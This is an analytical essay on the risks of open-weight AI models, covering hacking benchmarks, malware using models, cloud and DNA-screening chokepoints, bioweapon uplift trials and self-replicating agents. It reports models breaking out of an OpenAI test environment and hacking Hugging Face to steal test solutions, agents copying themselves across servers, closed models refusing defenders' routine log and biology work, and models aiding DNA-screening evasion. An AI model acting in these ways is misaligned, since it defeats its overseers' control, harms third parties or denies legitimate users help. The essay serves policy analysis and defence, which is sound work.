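Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got around this by repeating the request a few times. The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI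 used other providers for the open models, so the actual costs may differ.

The study understates what open models can do, because AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them, as a determined attacker would. But it also makes attacks look easier than they are, because the simulated networks had no defenders or defensive software and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI warns that the lag can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the jump that closed models made in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

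### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

That jump was mainly in building exploits. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes results from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of them, GPT-5.5 for 120, GPT-5.4 for 54, and the other models for fewer than 15 each.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, scored far below the best American models in a test of exploit development. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* used ExploitBench, which has 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each stage of an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The best American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.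 Those models reached the last stage, running arbitrary code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 didn't reach it for any.

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few answers on that subject to copy. Moonshot's removal of cyber data from training is another possible reason.

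On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. Even that rate could be useful to criminals. A gang that already had access to 100 networks as weakly defended as the simulation could expect to take over about ten. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any part of the simulated attack.

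GLM-5.3 followed in August and was much better at building exploits. In a comparison by Fasano and colleagues, with figures reported by Vonk, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview built 56, a gap small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had scored zero. One researcher had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for bugs for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown bugs and combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

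Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.ai said on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The lag on exploit building was therefore a little under five months, even after one of the largest jumps AISI had seen. By then, the best closed models had improved again. Baptista and Chen report that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

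Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model shares its base with GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. It calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, although Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model on hacking exercises. Either way, the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public when Z.ai improved it, so another well-resourced team could have done the same with its own copy. A test at release can therefore underestimate what a model will help people do after further training.

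Later measurements mostly agree. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The security company Irregular gave the model 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. Pogorelec reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) that the model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. Irregular first saw similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That suggests open models lag by about eight months on long attacks. This lag is longer than the one on exploits, which fits AISI's finding that open models fall further behind when an attack has many steps.

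Irregular's flaw-finding tests probably overstate GLM-5.3's ability to find unknown vulnerabilities. Irregular's staff had planted the flaws in open-source code, and in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what someone has changed, but this wouldn't help it find a flaw that was in the original all along.

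### Attacks known to have used open models

The clearest documented case ran on a hosted service. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that arrived in emails to government officials. LAMEHUG sent written requests to an open Qwen model through Hugging Face's service and ran the commands the model wrote to collect documents, whereas most malware carries its commands with it. CERT-UA attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group with links to Russian military intelligence. Such a group could easily afford its own hardware, but apparently found a commercial service more convenient. Security researchers later found more than 200 access keys in samples of the malware, so closing one account wouldn't have stopped it.

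Other tools avoid hosted services. De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox AI, a hacking tool that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and was built to run on private servers. In August 2025 the security company ESET found ransomware that used a privately hosted copy of a small open model from OpenAI. The ransomware was a prototype by researchers at New York University and had no victims, but criminals could build the same thing.

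No serious attack had been attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after its weights were released. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence that the release didn't cause an immediate wave of disasters. But a month is a short time for criminals to change their methods, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. If investigators can identify the model in one out of 20 attacks, there is a 36 per cent chance that even after 20 serious attacks using GLM-5.3, they have not identified it in any of them.

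De Gregorio points out that an attack through a hosted service leaves records with the provider, while an attack from a private server may leave none. Attackers therefore probably use private servers more often than the publicly known cases suggest.

### Which enforcement points can help?

The strongest argument for checks at cloud companies and inference providers is that repeated attacks require a lot of computing. Suppose a gang wants to run 1,000 attacks of 100 million tokens each. A workstation without data-centre GPUs might process 200 tokens a second, including text the model rereads, while a rented server with eight GPUs might process 20,000.

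| Hardware | One attack | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation | 5.8 days | 16 years |
| One rented server | 83 minutes | 58 days |
| Ten rented servers | 8 minutes | 6 days |

At $3 an hour per GPU, the 1,000 attacks would cost about $33,000, which is within the hypothetical gang's $50,000 budget. The gang could not wait 16 years, so it would have to rent GPUs.

Making computing more expensive would do little to deter a ransomware gang. If one attack in 100 leads to a $200,000 ransom, each attack brings in $2,000 on average and costs $33 to run. If cloud companies close the gang's account after every 50 attacks, and each new false identity costs $500, a campaign of 1,000 attacks requires 20 identities. This adds $10,000 to the cost of a campaign that brings in $2 million. The checks are more useful for the evidence they create. Twenty accounts leave 20 sets of payment details and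 connection records, and police need only one of them to lead to a real person. Closing an account in the middle of an attack may also give the victim time to notice it.

This argument applies to breaking into networks, where the agent has to adapt to each victim. It applies much less to making exploits, because an attacker can build one and reuse it on everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. A patient attacker could run a job that small on a machine at home, without using a cloud company.

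Inference providers can read the requests and easily recognise long lists of attack commands, but they have difficulty telling who sent them. Identity checks help, but an attacker can get around them with a stolen account until its owner or the provider notices. During the OpenAI test that ended in the Hugging Face break-in, the models found working credentials left exposed on the internet and used them to enter four accounts on four other services (OpenAI, 2026). A criminal's agent could look for a provider's access keys in the same way. Providers in countries that don't cooperate with foreign police are a more lasting problem, because a gang can use one openly for years.

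Hosting sites can delete models stripped of their safeguards, but this gives limited protection against hacking. When Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3, it refused no requests. An attacker who can get that much help from the original doesn't need a stripped copy. A site would have to remove the original too, which would also disrupt the legitimate uses that depend on it. A list of approved models built into chips has the same weakness if it includes the official model.

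State groups can avoid all of these checks, but LAMEHUG suggests they don't always do so. A provider that looks for attack traffic may still catch some of them or force them onto their own servers. Those servers cost a state very little, but a group that uses them can no longer hide among the thousands of innocent customers of a shared service.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The test environment had no direct internet access, but it was connected to a go-between server for installing software. According to OpenAI, the models found an unknown vulnerability in that server and moved through the research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the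 test's solutions, broke in, and took the solutions from its production database.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attack began when a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing servers. The attacker then collected passwords and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort real warnings from noise, detected the intrusion.

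Hugging Face's security team needed a model to read the log and find out what the attacker had touched. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable, refused because the log was full of live attack commands. The team used GLM-5.2 instead and did in hours what would usually take days. At that point, nobody at Hugging Face knew who the attacker was.

Willison calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security. It certainly shows that filters can hinder defenders when they apply regardless of who is asking. The models refused the team's requests during an emergency, before the team knew which credentials the attacker had. If every inference provider and every chip had enforced the same rule, the team would have had to read the log without a capable model.

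The investigation is weaker evidence that defenders need open models with advanced hacking ability, because reading a log takes much less dangerous skill than building an exploit. GLM-5.2 read the logs well but scored zero on Anthropic's test of taking full control of a program. A rule that restricted only models with the abilities of GLM-5.3 would not have affected the investigation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry also found GLM-5.2 good enough to recommend for defensive work.

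Vetted access to a closed model would have solved part of the problem. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the attack, and could have done so before. But most victims are less prominent, and a small hospital is unlikely to apply before it is attacked. Using a closed model also means sending the log to another company, whereas Hugging Face kept the attacker's data and its own stolen credentials in-house.

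The attackers in the break-in were closed models that their developer was running without filters, so the incident also doesn't show how much harm open models do. No hosting site, cloud check or chip licence aimed at open weights would have stopped them. Hugging Face's monitoring stopped them because it looked for suspicious behaviour on the network and didn't depend on identifying the model behind it.

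### Turning a head start into patches

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026, about 20 weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. A head start like this is useful only if, before it ends, defenders find the vulnerabilities, software makers write patches, and everyone who runs the software installs them. AI has made finding vulnerabilities much faster, as the thousands found in Glasswing show. It helps less with installing patches, which often means taking a machine out of service and checking that everything still works afterwards.

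Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at vulnerabilities that the US government lists as already used by attackers. Mass attacks on a newly listed vulnerability typically began within five days, but organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the vulnerabilities after a patch became available. After a year, 8 per cent were still open. If the unpatched share had kept halving every 55 days, only 1 per cent would have remained. Some machines, such as a scanner whose manufacturer no longer supplies updates, evidently stay unpatched however much time passes.

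At that pace, a 20-week head start may not be enough to patch most machines. Suppose a defender finds a flaw one month in and the software's maker takes two months to release a patch. That leaves about seven and a half weeks to install it, so roughly half the affected machines have the patch when the open model is released. Z.ai's two-week delay was far too short for this whole process, though it could help partners with early access who already knew of a flaw and had a patch nearly ready.

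Patches also create a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was fixed, and then attack machines that don't have the patch yet. Anthropic's security researchers note that a large share of real harm comes from such flaws, known as N-days, which are public but patched on only some devices. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected attacks on known, unpatched flaws to increase in the months after Mythos Preview. ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, which is a closely related skill. An open model that does well on this benchmark makes slow patching more dangerous, even if the model never finds a new flaw.

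Slow patching let the WannaCry worm disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts in 2017, even though Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw 59 days before the worm spread. Under the earlier formula for the value of delay, delaying the worm another two months would have prevented much of that harm if the hospitals had been installing the patch, and almost none if they hadn't started.

Early access helps most when it goes to makers of software that updates itself. A browser company can fix a flaw and get the patch onto most users' computers within days or weeks, so a few months' warning is plenty. A hospital with an old scanner gains nothing from a patch it can't install. It has to disconnect the scanner from the rest of the network, which it can do before anyone finds the flaw.

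## Biological and chemical weapons

A ransomware gang can make money even if most of its attacks on hospitals fail. Someone who wants to kill people with a disease or a poison may need only one success. Few people try and most of them fail, but a virus that spreads from person to person could kill millions, and nobody can protect a population in a few days the way they can patch software. An AI model can advise an attacker, who still has to obtain materials and do the physical work. Outside enforcers can do much more to restrict access to the materials than to the advice.

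### Few attackers and very large harm

For these weapons, laboratory skill matters more than skill with AI models. A novice working alone has almost no laboratory skill, while a trained biologist or chemist has a good deal, though perhaps in the wrong specialty. An organised group can recruit specialists and buy equipment. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did both before it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. A state programme already employs the experts it needs, so it probably gains least from an open model.

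The values in the earlier formula for expected harm are very different here than for hacking. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to release a dangerous virus, each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and a success kills a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, although about 999 years in every 1,000 pass without a successful attack. If a model raises each person's chance by 40 per cent, it adds 400 expected deaths a year, but counting incidents would not reveal the change for centuries. A few years without a biological attack are therefore almost no evidence that open models are safe.

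The worst chemical attack would kill fewer people than the worst biological one because a poison doesn't reproduce, so killing more people takes more of the chemical.

Companies have worried mostly about novices, because many more people lack the skills to make these weapons than have them. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models gave such help, and the models were closed.

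### Advice takes little computing

In AISI's tests, one attempt to break into a simulated network used up to 100 million tokens. Laboratory advice takes far fewer. At 30 tokens a second, one machine generates a million tokens, roughly the length of the Bible, in about nine hours, and 100 million in 39 days. An attack run of that size would take less time, because many of its tokens are input, which a machine processes much faster than it generates output.

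*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recorded how much help novices asked for during eight weeks of laboratory work. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens over 39 four-hour sessions. Even the workstation described earlier, which has no data-centre GPUs and runs GLM-5.2 at ten tokens a second at best, could have produced that many in about an hour per session.

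Checks on chips and cloud computing therefore do little to stop attackers from getting advice from a model. A cloud company can't distinguish an attacker who rents a server for a few evenings from a student with a project. A threshold on computing power low enough to flag a million tokens would flag every customer. Price doesn't deter anyone either, because a million tokens cost about 46 cents at the rate AISI calculated for GLM-5.2. Once a good enough model fits on a consumer graphics card, the attacker doesn't need to rent anything.

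An inference provider can read its users' conversations. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. So even skilled scientists sometimes use a service that keeps logs. A provider of open models could monitor for similar use, but it would catch only people who had not thought to run the model themselves.

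Monitoring conversations also burdens biologists, whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5 refusing, on biosecurity grounds, to research a method for preparing clinical samples. Earlier versions had refused test questions about the structure of DNA. Open-weight models consistently answered such questions even though nobody had removed their refusals, so biologists have a legitimate reason to prefer them.

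### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether models help beginners with this kind of physical work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the tasks, and the people who judged the results didn't know which participants had used a model.

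Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance easily explains that difference. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through a task before stopping. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

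The main result is less reassuring than it sounds because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues designed the trial for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the invented example above, doubling each attacker's chance would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, and this trial could easily have missed an effect of that size.

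Smaller trials had pointed the other way. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that Anthropic's internal trials found that AI gave notable help with acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. But the paper describes earlier studies as extremely small, with 8 to 10 participants in some cases. Most public studies before the Boston trial tested planning and finding information, where a model that writes well has an obvious advantage.

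The Boston participants used models without safety filters, so they had roughly the help that an open model of the same ability would give with its safeguards removed. In other respects they had an easier time than an attacker would, because they were given a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

The age of the models matters more. Participants began with OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Researchers had tended to attribute the lack of uplift to missing tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. If bad advice also contributed, better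 models will remove part of the obstacle. The paper found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026.

It is still unclear how much this would help a beginner. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show hand technique. More accurate text won't show that. Only repeating the trial with current models could show how much of the failure came from the advice and how much from participants' manual skill.

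### Open models since 2025

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make a version as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse almost nothing, which didn't damage its abilities. They then trained it on biology problems and on using a web browser to research them.

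The altered model did worse than o3 on every in-house biology test except one, where it led by a single point. It was well below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

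Wallace and colleagues also found that on most of the tests some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, so its release added little risk. Because they had not retrained the other models, they probably underestimated the risk those models already posed and overestimated how much gpt-oss added to it.

The study used about as strong an attacker as one could reasonably expect outside a government, so it is good evidence about gpt-oss, though poor evidence about the open models of late 2026. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed system, as High capability in biology in July 2025. If open models trail closed ones in biology by the 6 to 10 months that AISI estimated for hacking at the time, they matched ChatGPT Agent between January and May 2026. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open models might eventually reach High.

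Public tests of the newer open models in biology are much less thorough. In a comparison described on bede.im, an expert molecular biologist graded the models' reports on the clinical-sample question. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro each got 85 per cent and Claude Opus 5 got 75, but the two open models ran at maximum effort and Opus 5 ran at "high". Kimi K3 also got 75 at that setting. One harmless question with one grader can't establish a ranking, but the result suggests that open models are no longer far behind on this sort of research.

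In Concordia AI's jailbreak tests of V4 Pro, guardrails helped most in biology, but the tests don't show how useful the model's answers would be to an attacker.

Closed models give some indication of what open models may soon be able to do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's November model highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. An open model that matched it might still be well ahead of anything the Boston participants used.

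### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biologists routinely order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which builds it chemically and posts it to them. Some laboratories can make DNA on the spot with their own benchtop synthesiser. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe the conversion of a digital sequence into physical material as the key chokepoint for stopping misuse. A supplier can check an order in the same way whether the customer got the idea from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

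Screening software compares the sequence a customer has ordered with those of known organisms and toxins. If the closest match belongs to a dangerous pathogen or toxin on an official list, the software flags a "sequence of concern". A specialist may then have to review it, because harmless organisms share many sequences with dangerous ones.

Suppliers also check their customers. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* compares the American rules with British guidance, under which suppliers should confirm a customer's identity for every order and ask for updated details every 18 months. Customers should declare any sequences of concern, and for some organisms they also have to prove that they may legally hold the material. This is usually easy for a hospital laboratory that works on a dangerous virus, but not for an unknown customer with a new company and a home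 address.

Most large suppliers began screening voluntarily. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer, which helped draw attention to the problem. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, later set common standards, partly so that a customer rejected by one company could not go to another.

### Who has to screen

Governments have been slower to require screening. Mehta and Hopkins describe the rules outside the United States, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the US policy of 5 November 2026.

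| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers that screen | Issued November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers, customers and makers of benchtop machines | Published October 2024, voluntary |
| European Union | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
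| New Zealand | A gene technology bill would make screening compulsory | Stalled |
| China | No national rule, though large suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium | Voluntary |

The American policy improves considerably on the 2024 framework it replaces. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), whereas the first stage of the old framework started at 200. They must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that approved software hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

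But the policy works through research grants. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of worldwide purchases at 30 to 40 per cent. If funded organisations buy in proportion to their numbers, the policy directly covers only about 23 to 30 per cent of the world market.

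A person planning an attack with private money is in the quarter without a grant. The policy would still stop that person if suppliers screened everyone, which may be simpler for them than keeping two systems. NTI points out that suppliers aren't required to do this, and that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the duty to all suppliers. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed such legislation because they now compete with firms that avoid the cost of screening. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter published in GEN in June, also called for it.

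王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further doubts from biosecurity researchers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about people who split an order among several suppliers so that none receives enough of it to recognise what it is. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The proposed checks in AI chips have the same limit. Gronvall also notes that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move to verified screening but questions whether NIST will get the money to carry it out.

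### Tests of the screening

Screening of DNA orders has sometimes done badly against people who try to get around it. In a test arranged with the FBI and reported in 2024, a team at MIT that included Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. An attacker who used the same disguises would probably have obtained the fragments from the first supplier they tried. Undisguised orders are much easier to catch, so the test is weak evidence of how screening performs against a careless novice.

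AI can also redesign dangerous proteins in ways that screening programs may miss. In October 2025 a group led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used protein-design software to produce, on a computer, more than 70,000 versions of 72 dangerous proteins with altered sequences. The software predicted that many of these versions might still work, and screening programs missed a large share of them. The researchers privately warned suppliers and the makers of the programs, who improved the programs before publication. The updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

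The repair shows that screening can improve quickly when friendly testers find a weakness first, which is what Glasswing was meant to help them do in software. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so they don't know how many of the remaining 3 per cent would have been harmful. Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI-designed sequences could make screening against fixed lists obsolete. NIST's new duties include testing the programs, which should help if it has the staff to keep up with the design tools.

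Screening is therefore less independent of AI models than it appears. In a SecureBio test, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, running without its outer filters, rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time. A developer can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a model stripped of its refusals could also weaken screening, though its answers may be wrong.

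Even imperfect screening is a serious obstacle if attackers can't tell which suppliers are lax. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. The targets are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and for enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily find the gaps. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those caught a given order, a randomly chosen supplier would stop it 72 per cent of the time. An attacker who kept trying would trigger an average of 2.6 alerts before an order got through.

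Each of those alerts could bring a visit from the police, whereas someone looking for an unrestricted model can try one download site after another without that risk. But the deterrent disappears if one supplier becomes known for never checking, because attackers will all go there first.

### Controls on chemical precursors

A precursor is a chemical used to make another, in this case a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, divides toxic chemicals and precursors into three lists, largely according to their legitimate uses. Member states must declare many of the plants that handle these chemicals, and international inspectors visit some of those plants. The Australia Group, which includes more than 40 governments, coordinates export controls on precursors and equipment.

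Chemical orders are harder to screen than DNA orders in one respect, because the same common industrial chemical can go into pesticides or weapons. A DNA supplier can identify the source organism from a long enough sequence, but a chemical supplier has to judge the customer, the quantity and the combination of orders. Aum Shinrikyo evaded such checks by buying its materials through front companies.

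However, an attacker who wants to kill many people with a chemical needs a lot of it, and large purchases by an unknown firm attract suppliers' attention. A pathogen multiplies, so a tiny amount of starting material may be enough. Chemical controls also rest on a treaty that nearly every country has joined, while no comparable agreement covers DNA orders. But some poisonous chemicals are so widely used that governments hardly restrict them, and an open model could point an attacker towards those.

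### Which attackers do the checks stop?

| Attacker | Checks on the use of models | DNA screening | Precursor controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice working alone | May stop a careless one who uses a hosted service | Strong obstacle where suppliers screen | Strong obstacle for listed chemicals |
| Trained scientist | Easy to avoid | Weaker, especially for someone with a genuine laboratory | Weaker, especially for someone with a genuine laboratory |
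| Organised group with money | Easy to avoid | Delay and risk of discovery | Delay and risk of discovery |
| State programme | No effect | Hardly any effect | Export controls may slow it |

Checks on the use of models fail mainly because too much of the dangerous use can bypass them. They also can't make evasion expensive, because an attacker needs only one copy of a model and a modest computer. When an inference provider does see the conversation, a filter strict enough to meaningfully reduce the risk also blocks ordinary questions from biologists.

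Most of the same premises hold better for DNA screening. A person without access to a pathogen often has to order its genetic material from a supplier, who can examine the order without guessing every customer's intentions. Most customers never order anything on the screening lists, so careful screening inconveniences them little. Screening misses people who can obtain a pathogen another way. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a government scientist who already worked with anthrax, and screening orders would not have stopped him.

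Screening also makes up for mistakes in the other layers reasonably well. Suppose that in the invented example half of the ten attackers need synthetic DNA, and that screening stops 72 per cent of those while the others carry on as before. If all ten have the same chance of success, expected deaths fall from 1,000 to 640 a year. This benefit is large even though screening doesn't affect the half who can avoid ordering DNA, but it shrinks if they are also the most skilled, which seems likely.

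This benefit gives a developer only a weak reason to release a model with strong abilities in biology, because the weights would stay in circulation even if the screening stopped. The American policy won't be in full force until October 2027, and NTI notes that a later administration could revise it.

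## Escaped AI systems, governments, and abuse that needs only a small model

DNA suppliers can obstruct a biological attack because the attacker often needs something they sell. Similarly, an AI system running without human direction always needs a computer, which usually belongs to somebody who could switch it off. A government has its own computers, so it doesn't depend on an outside owner in this way. Someone who wants a fake nude image of a classmate needs only a home computer or a phone app, so different companies have to deal with this kind of abuse.

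### What an escaped system needs

An escaped system is one that copies itself to new machines and keeps running without anyone directing it. Sourbut distinguishes this from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment (*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, 2026). Both happened in 2026, while full escape remains hypothetical.

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from spring 2025, breaks down the ability to escape into four parts. The table lists them with later results and the parties best placed to interfere.

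| Ability | What tests have found | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | Models struggled against realistic security in 2025 | The developer, but nobody if the weights are public |
| Obtaining money or computers | Models used cloud companies' websites and cryptocurrency well, but failed identity checks | Cloud and payment companies |
| Installing a working copy elsewhere | Weak in 2025, much better in 2026 on easy targets | The owner of the target machine |
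| Staying there without being shut down | Weak in 2025 | Cloud companies, machine owners, police |

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. AISI still thought success in real conditions unlikely, partly because a system has to complete the steps in sequence undetected. If the steps were independent, a system that completed each of four steps 60 per cent of the time would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

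In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested some of the steps together by telling an agent to hack a server, steal its login details and install a working AI model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 succeeded 6 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, 81 per cent. The Claude models installed an open Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that fits on one GPU, installed copies of itself in 33 per cent of runs. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, so today's best models would probably do better.

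In a longer test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. At a success rate of one in three per machine, about one attempt in 27 would succeed on all three targets, so the test shows that such a chain is possible but not that it is likely.

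The targets were also easy. Each had one planted flaw and no defences, and kept login details where the agent could find them. The agent did not have to work out which machine to attack. A critic quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* likened the test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

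### A worm that thinks on stolen computers

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm built around a small open model in a setting closer to an office network. The network was isolated and had 33 machines with common vulnerabilities. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed another copy of the model there. Captured machines without a GPU sent their queries to a machine running the model.

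Earlier researchers had doubted that such small models could do this, because the models forget what they have tried and know too little about hacking. The harness compensated by storing the worm's discoveries and supplying technical details when the model needed them. The worm also read public advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities published after the model's training ended. One patch would therefore not stop it as a patch stopped WannaCry, which depended on one particular flaw.

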